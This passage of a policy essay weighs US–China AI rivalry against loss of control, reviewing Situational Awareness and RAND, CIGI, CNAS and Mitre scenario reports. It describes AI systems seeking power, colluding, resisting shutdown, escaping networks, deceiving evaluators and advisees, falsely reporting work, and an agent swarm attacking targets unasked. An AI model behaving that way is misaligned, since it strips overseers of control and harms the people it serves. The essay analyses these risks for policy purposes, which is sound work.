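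Someone can rank China as the central threat and still care about alignment. If alignment is solvable but requires caution, the country that is ahead is best placed to be cautious. Anthropic adds that a large lead would improve the prospects for safety talks with China. This argument assumes that the leader would use its lead for these purposes.

President Trump holds a cruder version of this view. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), a news analysis of the rivalry, describes him as opposing a slowdown in AI development and believing that "whoever wins AI wins". Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line. Its view can justify less risk than Trump's, because a country can survive losing one round of a long contest.

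### *Situational Awareness*

An earlier version of the argument does treat the contest as something one side wins. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) argued over 165 pages that AGI was coming soon and would decide the balance of power between the United States and China. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and had since founded an investment firm focused on AGI.

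Aschenbrenner notes that the computing power used to train leading models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and that algorithms were improving at about the same rate. Combined, these trends give a tenfold gain every year, or ten-thousandfold over four years. He adds "unhobbling", his term for changes that turn a chatbot into an agent able to carry out long tasks. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, and concludes that another jump of that size could produce AGI by 2027. Hundreds of millions of copies of that AGI could then automate AI research and compress ten years of progress on algorithms into one.

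In Aschenbrenner's scenario, superintelligence brings what he calls a decisive economic and military advantage. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest that a reader posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes this advantage to superintelligence massively accelerating every field of science and technology. In an interview quoted in Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), Aschenbrenner said the survival of both liberal democracy and the Chinese Communist Party would be at stake.

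Leopold Aschenbrenner takes alignment more seriously than Anthropic does in *2028*. In his chapter summaries, which Bmann Consulting's *Situational Awareness* reposts, he describes reliably controlling AI systems much smarter than humans as an unsolved technical problem. He thinks the problem is solvable, but that things could easily go wrong during a rapid intelligence explosion, with catastrophic results.

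Yet he thinks the United States has to go through the explosion despite the risk of losing control. In his summary of the chapter on China, reproduced by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he asks whether the free world can keep its advantage over the authoritarian powers and then whether it can avoid destroying itself on the way. He expects the government to take charge through its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

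Aschenbrenner accuses American companies of handing the key secrets of AGI to China by guarding them badly. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, most American safety work becomes irrelevant if China steals the weights, because the thieves do not have to follow it. Keeping secrets from Beijing is therefore necessary for making AI safe as well as for winning the race.

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo et al. both describe a sudden acceleration once AI automates AI research, companies with poor security, and a government that steps in late. They differ on whether researchers can solve alignment at full speed. If researchers can, an American victory is worth having, and the main danger is that China gets there first. If they can't, the race Aschenbrenner describes leads to the race ending of *AI 2027*.

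### How soon, and how decisive

*AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), published on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, disputed both the timeline and the stakes. Kannegieter argued that language models could not reason about unfamiliar problems, that good training data might run out, and that nobody knew how to stop models from inventing facts. As evidence, he cited abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43 percent and people averaged 84 percent.

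Kannegieter's main example of a lasting weakness did not last two years. In *Claude Opus 5*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5 percent on the first version of the puzzles. Success on puzzles does not establish that AGI will arrive by 2027.

His argument about the stakes holds up better. He wrote that leaders who believe a few years will decide their country's survival can justify almost anything, including nationalizing AI companies and shutting out foreign researchers. He compared this with the Cold War belief that if one country fell to communism, its neighbors would follow, which helped lead the United States into Vietnam. If AGI were ten years further away, governments would have ten more years for safety research and building trust. But he accepted that if AGI were only three years away, there would not be enough time to develop new safety solutions.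 A short timeline therefore makes the race look more urgent and also makes loss of control more likely, so it does not by itself favor ranking either threat above the other.

In ChinAI, Ding makes a similar complaint about *2028*. He has been hearing since 2017 that AGI is two years away, and he notes that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic may not have moved the date, though, since expecting such AI to have arrived by 2028 is consistent with expecting it in 2027.

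Ding's stronger objection is that general-purpose technologies spread slowly after they arrive, as did all of the more than ten he has studied. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and it mattered most in communications, transport and logistics rather than in spectacular weapons. He expects AI to need similar changes in how people work. When three engineers at OpenAI built a product without writing any code by hand, they spent every Friday for a while cleaning up the AI's bad code. Such changes would be much harder for a whole army.

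Ding also doubts that China would win on AI adoption, which Anthropic's bad scenario requires. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, despite strong domestic suppliers. Even a China that kept pace in AI would not necessarily spread repression around the world. Many people once expected the internet to spread democracy, and Ding thinks Anthropic is making the same mistake in reverse.

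A reader replied that Ding hardly considers the possibility that AI will improve itself and quickly become far more capable. The criticism is fair, because Ding's historical cases are technologies that people had to install and learn to use, and a sufficiently capable AI might do much of that work itself. But the reply supports Anthropic's timetable more than its ranking of the threats. If AI improves quickly enough to transform armies within two years, people also have only two years to learn how to control it.

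In *The Race to What?*, published in a newsletter on AI and education, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks why a small lead in models should outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. If AI does become powerful enough to make all of those unimportant, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. Ranking China as the greater threat therefore requires AI that is strong enough to upset the balance of power but not so strong that it escapes its owners. That period could last for years. Aschenbrenner's view allows for a much shorter one than Anthropic's, because he expects human-level AI to become vastly superhuman soon afterward.

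### Whether the warning feeds the race

Other critics argue that treating China's lead as the central threat encourages an arms race. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another, which then arms itself in response. *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly argues that, by treating AI as a matter of national rather than human survival, *Situational Awareness* encourages the military competition it claims only to predict.

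The Chinese reaction to *2028* fits the pattern. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) complained that Anthropic had asked Washington to slow China down instead of calling for dialogue. Chinese state media would probably object to chip controls whatever reasons Anthropic gave, so the complaint is weak evidence that the paper made anything worse. The critics also need a reason to think China would hold back if America did. Aschenbrenner could answer that the competition began before he described it.

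The two priorities may conflict less than they seem to. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would change the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. Someone who considers China the main threat could accept those demands and give up little. A unilateral halt would set the US back more, but most people who want a pause want China to join it.

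### Anthropic's warning four months later

In September, Amodei (2026) put loss of control at the center of his argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower progress so that safety work could catch up. He was concerned because AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked targets that nobody asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could take over the entire internet.

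According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Anthropic's CEO wrote in an essay that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" to the world, and asked Washington to keep its restrictions on chips. He also wrote that a worldwide slowdown would require China's cooperation. China's foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook. Trump, by contrast, said that calls for a slowdown could let China overtake the United States.

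By the four tests, the essay ranks the threats differently from *2028*. Its main recommendation now responds to the danger of an AI system acting against people's wishes, while China limits how far democracies can safely slow down. Amodei proposes that AI companies accept outside evaluators, and that democracies then coordinate their pace and seek verifiable agreements with authoritarian governments. Unlike the joint slowdown in *AI 2040: Plan A*, his plan is meant to gain time for safety without giving up the American lead.

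## Think-tank scenario sets that list loss of control among several risks

An official who had planned only for the danger that Anthropic stressed in May 2026 would have had to start again after Amodei's essay in September. Think-tank researchers often try to avoid this problem by giving officials several possible futures without ranking them. Loss of control appears on all the main lists, but researchers define it differently and devote different amounts of space to it.

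### How RAND built its eight scenarios

*Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel and colleagues, assumes that AGI is possible and will transform the world. Its method borrows from assumption-based planning, which RAND published in 1993. Planners write down the assumptions behind a plan, ask how each could fail, and choose signposts, which are events that would warn them of a failure. Each of the paper's eight scenarios is therefore a short story followed by a discussion of its assumptions.

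The researchers reviewed the literature, drafted a set of high-impact futures and tested it in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. They concede that the final set is not exhaustive and warn that most interviewees were AI experts, who may have drawn too much attention to technical questions.

The draft set had five futures, sorted by whether governance "wins" or "loses". In one of the losing futures, AGI itself won and the role of humans was uncertain. The final version sorts futures by what happens to the power of states, so the main question is now which governments gain from AGI rather than whether anyone governs it. Pavel and colleagues report that the experts disliked the simple question of whether the United States wins, and the final set also includes futures in which both the United States and its adversaries lose power, or in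 which nobody finishes building AGI.

In RAND's *AI and Geopolitics*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) observed that public debate had focused more on inequality, lost jobs and human extinction than on geopolitics. They argued that governments would need new rules for AI whether or not it threatened human survival.

The other axis of the 2025 grid is how many actors develop AGI. Expensive chips and strict export controls make a single leader more likely, while stolen weights or a cheap new technique would let many others develop AGI too. The researchers chose this axis partly because governments can influence it. The table below reproduces the grid and adds misalignment's role in each scenario.

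| Who gains power | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads (alignment assumed to work) | The New '90s (alignment assumed to work) |
| US adversaries | Cold War 2 (misalignment a background hazard) | Authoritarian Advantage (alignment assumed to work) |
| Neither | The Wild Frontier (misalignment a background hazard) | The AGI Coup (misalignment the cause) |
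| Nobody, because AGI development stops | The Corked Bottle (an AI malfunction the trigger) | Mushroom Cloud Computing (no role for misalignment) |

### What misalignment does in each scenario

In the scenario "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI. It helps attackers and defenders about equally, so no army gains a sudden advantage. American companies adopt it quickly, and Washington and its allies deny China and Russia the chips and data they need to keep up. The scenario requires AGI to do what its developers want, which Pavel and colleagues call a significant assumption. They note that AI researchers still debate whether and how this can be achieved.

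The New '90s takes its name from the decade when the United States had no serious rival. AI turns out to be much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control of AI development. Other countries build AGI more than a year later and are years behind in using it. The scenario again depends partly on successful alignment, but the researchers do not describe how the Americans achieved it.

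China comes out ahead in Authoritarian Advantage because its government adopts AI faster and copes better with the disruption. Surveillance systems identify dissidents with near-perfect accuracy, and Beijing sells the technology in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. Americans struggle with unemployment, disinformation and unrest. Dictators' subordinates tend to tell them what they want to hear, and AGI solves this problem because, according to Pavel and colleagues, it is "inherently loyal and presumably truthful". In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the Chinese government falls because it trusts an AI adviser that is neither loyal nor truthful. The RAND researchers question the assumption that AI is reliable when that assumption favors the democracies, but here they mostly accept it.

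Cold War 2 ends in a rough balance between the United States and China, which RAND counts as a gain for China because the Americans have lost their lead. Both countries build autonomous weapons, and each tries to make other nations depend on its AI. They have little room to cooperate on safety, and their different standards make a catastrophic failure from misalignment or malicious use more likely, though none occurs in the scenario.

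In The Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap. Corporations, criminals and political radicals all have it, and some reckless developers build superintelligence. People use AI for tasks too complicated for anyone to check, and some systems damage infrastructure or falsely report that they are working. Misalignment adds to the chaos, but states lose power mainly because so many other groups gain it.

In The Corked Bottle, an AI malfunction damages critical infrastructure, and frightened governments sign a treaty that limits AGI development and lets inspectors monitor data centers. The United States and China both cheat, but the treaty still slows their work. Pavel and colleagues don't say whether the AI had goals of its own or was just faulty. The rest of the scenario is about the familiar difficulty of enforcing arms control between rivals.

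In Mushroom Cloud Computing, conflict can arise without any AI malfunction. China's leaders see the American lead and the controls on chips as slow strangulation, much as Japan's leaders saw American sanctions before Pearl Harbor, and they may threaten Taiwan in response. Their beliefs about what AGI will do for the United States matter more than what it can actually do. The researchers note that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and deep trade ties, which might make it more cautious. They also assume that seizing or destroying a few key sites would stop a rival's AI program, but it might not.

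### The AGI Coup

Misalignment causes the ending in only one of RAND's scenarios. In The AGI Coup, a few wealthy companies race to put superhuman AI into chip design, software and the armed forces, and anyone more cautious falls behind. The hurried training leaves the AIs with a tendency to seek power and the chance to do so. They cooperate with each other and become so essential that people cannot switch them off, even after noticing their misbehavior. A coalition under AGI control becomes the world's dominant power.

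Pavel and colleagues set out four assumptions behind this story:

- Capable AI systems can acquire goals that conflict with human interests. The researchers cite experiments in which systems learned goals their trainers had not intended, and theoretical work suggesting that many kinds of autonomous agents would seek power.
- Safeguards fail. People tend to defer to automated judgments, especially when they are in a hurry or can't easily check them. Some AI companies also plan to have AI systems oversee more advanced ones, which could compound any errors.
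- The AIs collude effectively. Early research suggested that language models could do this, but the scenario requires collusion on a much greater scale.
- Together the AIs can overthrow existing governments. The researchers find this hard to assess, because it depends on how capable the systems are and how well states defend themselves.

The collusion assumption is easier to accept now that a swarm of OpenAI agents has attacked Hugging Face, in July 2026, a year after RAND published the report. The attack is much weaker evidence about whether AI could overthrow a government.

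The researchers also mention a quieter route, in which people hand authority to AGI because it runs things more efficiently, and misaligned systems then use that authority for their own ends. They call this highly speculative. They also don't try to explain how a sudden coup would work, saying that knowledge of human coups is of limited use.

The other seven scenarios have closer historical parallels, such as the Cold War arms race, the spread of nuclear weapons and the attack on Pearl Harbor, so their mechanisms are easier to picture. A reader could therefore think the AGI Coup less likely just because nothing like it has happened. RAND's researchers seem aware of this problem, since they quote the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable.

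RAND's publicity favored the more familiar scenarios. Its newsletter item *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), which geopolitic.ro (2025) reposted, uses Cold War 2, The New '90s and The Corked Bottle as its examples. It mentions that AI might malfunction, but not that it might take over.

### What a measure of national power leaves out

RAND's grid records whether the United States and its adversaries have more or less power than before AGI. If AI killed everyone, both would have less, so the outcome would belong in the same row as The Wild Frontier, where governments struggle against well-equipped criminals. The grid doesn't distinguish human extinction from a weakening of states. In The AGI Coup, humanity survives, but AGIs set much of global policy for their own benefit and people struggle to adapt.

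Timing is another difficulty. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the United States appears to be winning until shortly before its AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. An analyst who measured national power in 2029 would probably have placed that future in the top row, because power a state exercises through AI looks the same whether or not the state could take it back, at least until someone tries.

A takeover also doesn't fit neatly into either column. RAND puts The AGI Coup under development by one actor, although in the story several companies compete and their AIs conspire. The race ending of *AI 2027*, in which an American AI and a Chinese AI reach a secret deal, would fit better under development by several actors. The only scenario in that column in which both sides lose power is The Wild Frontier, where AI is too widespread for governments to manage. The AI Futures Project's scenarios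 suggest that competing AIs might bargain with each other at human expense, but a reader could conclude from RAND's grouping that AI takeover is mainly a danger when a few companies dominate, and that competition mainly brings disorder.

The grid still suits RAND's purpose of describing how AGI might change relations between states. Defense officials need to know what happens to alliances, chips and Taiwan, and an axis for human survival would have added little information about these. But they should not use the grid to judge which outcome would be worst.

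### RAND's five problems and CNAS's five mechanisms

Mitre gave the Senate a list of five problems rather than possible futures. Two of them, the "wonder weapon" and the slower shift in military power, are about which state is stronger. The others are nonexperts who use AGI as a "malicious mentor" to build weapons, AGI that acts as an independent entity, and instability caused by the race for AGI. He proposed using the list to check whether the next US National Defense Strategy dealt with AGI.

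One paragraph, under "Artificial Entities", covers both misalignment and loss of control. It describes an AGI with advanced programming skills that escapes onto the internet and makes decisions with far-reaching consequences. Mitre uses "misaligned" in the usual sense and treats loss of control as the extreme case, in which pursuing its objectives gives the system a reason to resist being turned off. This account is close to the AI-safety community's usual one but much shorter.

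The paragraph is about as long as those on the other problems, so the list gives little indication of their order of importance. Mitre's recorded remarks accompanying the testimony give a better indication of how he wanted officials to use the list. He said the government should prepare plans for a range of contingencies, such as a loss-of-control scenario or a technological surprise that puts China ahead. He did not say which of the two would be worse or more likely.

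In *Superpowers and AGI*, CNAS is more explicit that power is the subject. It proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could help or harm the geopolitical position of the United States or China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- downstream political effects

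In this framework, loss of control is one of the ways a superpower might gain or lose influence, which makes sense for an accident that damages one country. If an American AGI disabled the American power grid, China would gain relative to the United States. But if misaligned AI ruined both countries, the balance between them might hardly change, although the disaster would be much greater. CNAS considers more than relative power, since it also warns that the race could raise the risk of military conflict or disaster. But its five mechanisms are better suited to comparing two states than to weighing a danger they share.

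CNAS also divides the coming years into phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, then one is on the cusp of it, then one has it and the other does not, and finally both have it. The phases are based on how close each country is to having AGI, not on whether it can control it. Someone who ranks loss of control first would want a different division, because the situation changes completely if a country builds an AGI that it cannot switch off.

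A single report is weak evidence of how an institution ranks the threats. CNAS (2025) listed catastrophic risks as one of four areas in which competition with China could change the world, along with norms of conflict, state power and bioethics. CNAS's 2026 working paper, *Off Target*, is entirely about the problems that alignment raises for national security, at a time when both the United States and China want AI for intelligence and military planning.

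### Controllability as a variable

Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota, of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, wrote *AI National Security Scenarios* after a workshop in Ottawa in March 2025. CIGI and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, brought together about 30 people, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The report lists six risks:

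- criminals or terrorists using AI for physical attacks or cyberattacks
- economic and military decline in countries that adopt AI too slowly
- AI gradually replacing people in decision-making because countries adopt it too widely
- war between AI superpowers
- global tyranny under a single actor that controls AI
- a rogue superintelligence that threatens human existence

This list does not name China. A country that will not build the first AGI has reason to worry about tyranny under whoever does, and the report calls for safeguards against control by a single company, political leader or country. American reports usually treat a US lead as a good outcome.

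Cass-Beggs and da Mota build their scenarios from three uncertainties. AI capabilities can follow any of five paths, from a stall to superintelligence. Control can be high or low. The frontier can have many actors, two close competitors or a single leader. The scenarios cover five of the 30 possible combinations.

The scenarios begin with AI Stall, in which capabilities in 2030 are little better than in 2026 but the systems are more reliable. In Precarious Precipice, AI does many tasks better than people and may be one breakthrough away from AGI. The remaining three involve superintelligence. Hypercompetition has two or more controllable systems, Hyperpower has one, and Rogue ASI (artificial superintelligence) has at least one that nobody can control. No scenario stops at AGI, because the authors expect superintelligence to follow almost immediately once someone can run many copies of an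 AGI at high speed.

RAND states its assumption about control in the notes to each story, whereas CIGI makes control an axis along which its scenarios vary. Readers can therefore compare scenarios that all have superintelligence and two rival states but differ in whether the AI obeys. If it does, the main danger is a sudden war, though CIGI thinks a stable peace is also possible if each side's AI gives accurate advice about the benefits of coexistence. If the AI is uncontrollable, humanity's existence is in danger.

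The paper doubts that people could control a superintelligence at all, especially if it arrives soon. Researchers have already caught some current systems deceiving their evaluators, and the paper does not consider work on control and alignment to be on schedule. It includes controllable superintelligence anyway because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

The CIGI report uses "loss of control" for both a rogue superintelligence and gradual disempowerment. In gradual disempowerment, AI systems obey their users, but people hand over so many decisions to them that human workers and voters no longer matter. Each company or army automates because its competitors do. The usual alignment research wouldn't prevent this, because the systems are already doing what their owners ask.

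The gradual version ties loss of control closely to rivalry between states. In Precarious Precipice, a country that adopts too little AI falls behind its competitors, and one that adopts too much becomes fragile or slowly loses human control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota point out that no country may be able to stay at a safe level of adoption alone, because its competitors face the same pressure. The danger that China will get ahead then helps cause the loss of control, so ranking one above the other makes less sense than it does for a sudden takeover.

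### The case for leaving the threats unranked

The best argument against ranking the risks is that governments don't choose which crises they face. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, give three examples. The September 11 attacks ended George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, the Arab revolutions pulled Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset the Biden administration's hopes of a stable relationship with Moscow. In each case, policymakers could see many of the underlying trends but had mostly not planned for the worst outcomes. Chorev and Predd argue that nobody can know exactly how AI will develop, so leaders should prepare to adapt whether or not they expect much from the technology.

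This is a strong argument for writing several crisis plans. Suppose an official thinks there is a 15 percent chance that China will surprise the United States with a better AI in the next five years, and a 5 percent chance that an American AI will escape its developer's control. Each plan might take a dozen people a few months to write, and she would have one ready for either event even if she is wrong about which is more likely. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue similarly that a 5 percent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible to ignore the possibility.

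Ranking the dangers can also create false confidence. In The Dispatch (2025), a CNAS writer comments on the argument between AI optimists and doomers and recommends starting with humility, because no one knows whether AGI is possible or what it would do. Someone who has publicly called one danger the main one may find it harder to notice evidence for the other.

Some measures, such as guarding data centers, are useful however the risks are ranked. The Federation of American Scientists held a forum to look for such "no-regrets" actions.

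### Whether an unranked list still ranks

Even when an author declines to rank the threats, the way they are divided can work like a ranking. Suppose a ministry has no opinion about probabilities and splits 120 analysts equally among the items on a list. If it used RAND's eight scenarios, 15 analysts would work on AI takeover and 45 on the three futures in which China gains on the United States or may go to war with it. With Mitre's five problems, 24 would work on AI as an independent entity. With CIGI's six risks, 20 would work on rogue superintelligence, or 40 on loss of control if the ministry included gradual disempowerment. The danger is the same in each case, so these numbers differ only because the lists divide the subject differently.

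None of these authors proposes such an even split, and Pavel and colleagues say that their scenarios are not predictions. Loss of control sometimes gets at least as much space as the other outcomes. In the RAND report, the AGI Coup takes up about three pages, as many as the coalition of democracies and more than any of the other six scenarios.

Removing each threat in turn is a better test of its importance than counting pages. Without misalignment, RAND's set loses The AGI Coup, and The Corked Bottle might need a different kind of accident. The other six would need only small changes. Without rivalry between states, Cold War 2 and Mushroom Cloud Computing disappear, and the scenarios in which the United States or China comes out ahead lose most of their point. Only The Wild Frontier and The AGI Coup would remain much as they are. The set therefore depends more on rivalry, although RAND never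 calls it the greater danger.

Other RAND work has a similar structure. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the race to AGI, with the United States and China as the two main players. RAND (2026) describes national competition over AI as a pentathlon of five races, including races to build AGI, to gain military power from AI and to adopt it across the economy. It adds that accidents and misuse may become persistent, so that a country's net gain from AI will depend on how much damage they do. This account gives accidents considerable weight, but treats them as losses for the competing countries.

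The CIGI paper's list also has an implicit order, but the opposite one. The paper attaches existential risk only to the scenario with uncontrollable superintelligence. Hyperpower and Hypercompetition are dangerous too, but people would still be in charge of the AI. The paper also recommends that no one anywhere build AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate and qualified process has found the global risk tolerable.

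In RAND's defense, the most important assumptions in assumption-based planning are the ones that would ruin the plan if they failed, and by that standard alignment matters more than its single scenario suggests. The coalition of democracies, The New '90s and Authoritarian Advantage all require AI that obeys its owners. If it doesn't, each could turn into something like The AGI Coup. Pavel and colleagues say in their conclusion that alignment underlies all the scenarios. The grid shows loss of control as one possibility out of eight, but an official who uses the report as they intended, by asking what each future depends on, will keep coming back to it.

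Leaving the threats unranked works less well when two crises arrive together. Mitre has warned that progress on one of his five problems could make another worse. Suppose the leading American developer finds signs that its best model is misaligned in the same week that China releases a model just as capable. Officials following the plan for loss of control would switch the American model off, while officials following the plan for a Chinese surprise would give it more work. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* faces nearly the same choice, and its members could have both plans and still not know which to use.

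## The view that the race between states is the main danger

Each country's hurry gives the other a reason to hurry, so a suspect American model and an equally capable Chinese one could well appear in the same week. Some authors conclude that the two threats cannot be ranked separately. They argue that competition between states raises both the risk of war and the risk of losing control of AI, which makes the race itself the main danger. The race ending of *AI 2027* contains the loss-of-control half of this argument, because fear of DeepCent keeps Agent-4 running.

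RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned five papers on the subject. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about how dangerous the race is and why.

### How racing could lead to war and to loss of control

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, expects fierce competition to make four kinds of crisis more likely. Terrorists or criminals could use AI to carry out a biological attack or cyberattack. Automated weapons on two sides could set off a military version of the stock market's 2010 "flash crash", reacting to each other so quickly that a war escalates before any leader understands what is happening. A state could attack because it thinks a rival's AI will soon neutralize its nuclear weapons. Finally, people could lose control of an advanced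 system, which might break out of its network to pursue its goals with less interference.

Brundage argues that the race makes loss of control more likely because it leads companies to cut corners. Today's AI systems sometimes produce output that people are likely to accept as a solution instead of solving the problem. Fixing this may take great care, and a company in a close race has reasons not to take it. He points out that outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model in 2025, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

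Brundage concedes that better-organized testing explains some of the speedup. Most of his examples also involve American companies competing with each other. If OpenAI cuts corners to compete with Anthropic, an agreement between the United States and China won't prevent that unless the agreement also binds the companies.

Brundage's argument about war depends more directly on states. The Cold War superpowers had years to develop the idea of mutually assured destruction, set up hotlines and get used to talking to each other. He thinks AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government that gave AI more control over its weapons to keep up would also find it harder to stop a flash war or a disobedient system.

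Two other contributors, James Fearon and Karl Mueller, support only part of this case. Both write about the race as a possible cause of war, but neither makes Brundage's argument that it also causes loss of control. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI as an independent threat, and Mueller sets aside the possibility that AI might start wars by itself as unlikely and avoidable in the near term.

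### Kreps's case for going faster

Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period comes before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell how far their rivals have got. Governments can roughly estimate each other's nuclear strength by counting missiles, but much AI progress happens inside private code, data and computing clusters. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty led to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

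Faster development would shorten the uncertain period, provided governments could track it through published test results, the size of training runs and similar signs. Kreps would like governments to use AGI, once it arrives, to forecast how a crisis might unfold, including how an adversary might interpret a move or how a blockade would affect domestic politics. Rivals who ran similar simulations and got similar answers might misread each other less.

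In her disagreement with Brundage, Kreps is right only if racing doesn't make each year much more dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year of uncertainty carries a 2 percent chance of war. The total risk is about 26 percent over 15 years and about 10 percent over 5 years, so going three times as fast removes more than half the risk. But if the hurry also triples the yearly risk to 6 percent, the total over 5 years is about 27 percent, and going faster doesn't reduce the risk.

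The weakest part of her argument is that it requires transparency. She admits that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by revealing its progress while its rival hides its own, and that China might prefer secrecy. The collection's editors ask whether competitive pressure would make transparency less likely. That seems probable if each government expects the winner to gain a great deal.

Kreps's argument also depends on AGI giving honest forecasts. She discusses accidental errors, for which she wants shared procedures, but not an AI that deliberately misleads its users, as the AI advisers to both governments do in *AI 2027*. If AGI arrived sooner, governments would have less time to find out whether their advisers were honest. She expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, so her argument gives little support to anyone who wants superintelligence by 2028.

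### Whether coming first is worth a war

A race makes most sense to a government that expects AGI to give lasting power to whoever gets it first. Fearon doubts that AGI could give a state such power over a country with nuclear weapons. To invade such a country safely, an attacker would have to destroy or block nearly all of its warheads at once, in an operation that nobody can rehearse. Even without AGI, the defender could respond by using decoys, disconnecting its launch systems from outside networks, choosing its moves at random or smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities. Fearon expects AGI to do more harm by helping small groups make weapons of mass destruction or spread distrust.

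He also responds to people who assume that AGI could overcome any of these defenses. If it could, he argues, nobody could safely trust any government with it, including their own, so the rational response would be to try to stop everyone's work on AGI rather than to race. This argument applies even if researchers solve alignment, because it concerns what leaders would do with an obedient system.

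Fearon's case is strongest on conquest, but a country that could not safely invade its rival might still dominate the world economy. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes temporary gains from self-reinforcing ones, and allows that AGI, unlike earlier general-purpose technologies, might make an early lead last. A government could therefore accept Fearon's account of nuclear weapons and still have a reason to race.

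Leaders might also act on a false belief. Mueller argues that leaders' expectations of AGI matter more for the risk of war than its actual capabilities. A government that wrongly believed a rival was about to gain the ability to disarm it in a first strike would have the same motive to attack as one that was right. *Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants who believed in a first-mover advantage favored a more aggressive response.

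Mueller is not especially pessimistic about China, though. Like MIRI's reviewer, he thinks its leaders may be content to follow the Americans because they expect to make better use of AGI once it exists. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. Attacking American laboratories would then interrupt research that Chinese spies hoped to collect.

### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

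*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by the AI-safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes restraining the race by threatening sabotage. Its central idea is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) describe in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* as a counterpart to mutually assured destruction.

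A government that saw a rival bidding aggressively to dominate the world through AI would disrupt the project, perhaps with a covert cyberattack and if necessary by striking data centers. Each government would expect this and so would hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the AI superpowers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. They would combine deterrence with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors and to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces.

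MAIM is attractive because it addresses both threats. Once a state has disabled a rival's AI project, that project can neither give the rival world dominance nor produce an AI that escapes human control. A government that fears its rival has reason enough to sabotage the project, even if it isn't worried about misalignment.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on the question of when to act. A government knows when a nuclear weapon has exploded on its territory, and it retaliates afterward. Under MAIM, it would have to act before the harm occurred, based on a judgment about what a foreign training run was for. Mueller expects outsiders to have difficulty precisely tracking progress toward AGI, so a government could easily mistake a commercial project for a bid for dominance, or miss a real bid.

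Mueller also points out that when an attack costs little, a government may try it even if it will probably fail. Sabotage might therefore become routine instead of remaining a threat that restrains both sides. Another disadvantage of covert attacks is that the victim may not know whom to blame.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply to the proposal, calls MAIM compelling but rejects threats of preventive war as a way to limit AI. It recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

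### Riding out the race

In nuclear strategy, a force that can ride out an attack has enough weapons left to retaliate, so striking it first gains little. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the strategic developments that stabilized the Cold War for their AGI Rideout strategy. They argue that belief in a first-mover advantage drives an all-out race, and that the United States should make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' fast-changing AI weapons.

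These measures would make falling behind less frightening. If the United States expected to withstand whatever a Chinese AGI could do in its first year, it would have less reason to strike first or to deploy a system it didn't trust. Mistakes would also do less harm than under MAIM, because hardening a data center against an attack that never comes wastes money, while bombing one by mistake could start a war.

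Rideout and MAIM draw opposite lessons from the Cold War. MAIM depends on AI projects staying vulnerable, as cities were, while Rideout would protect them, as submarines protected warheads. If the United States followed Frelinger and Mueller's advice, a Chinese threat to sabotage American projects would become less credible and do less to restrain a reckless American company.

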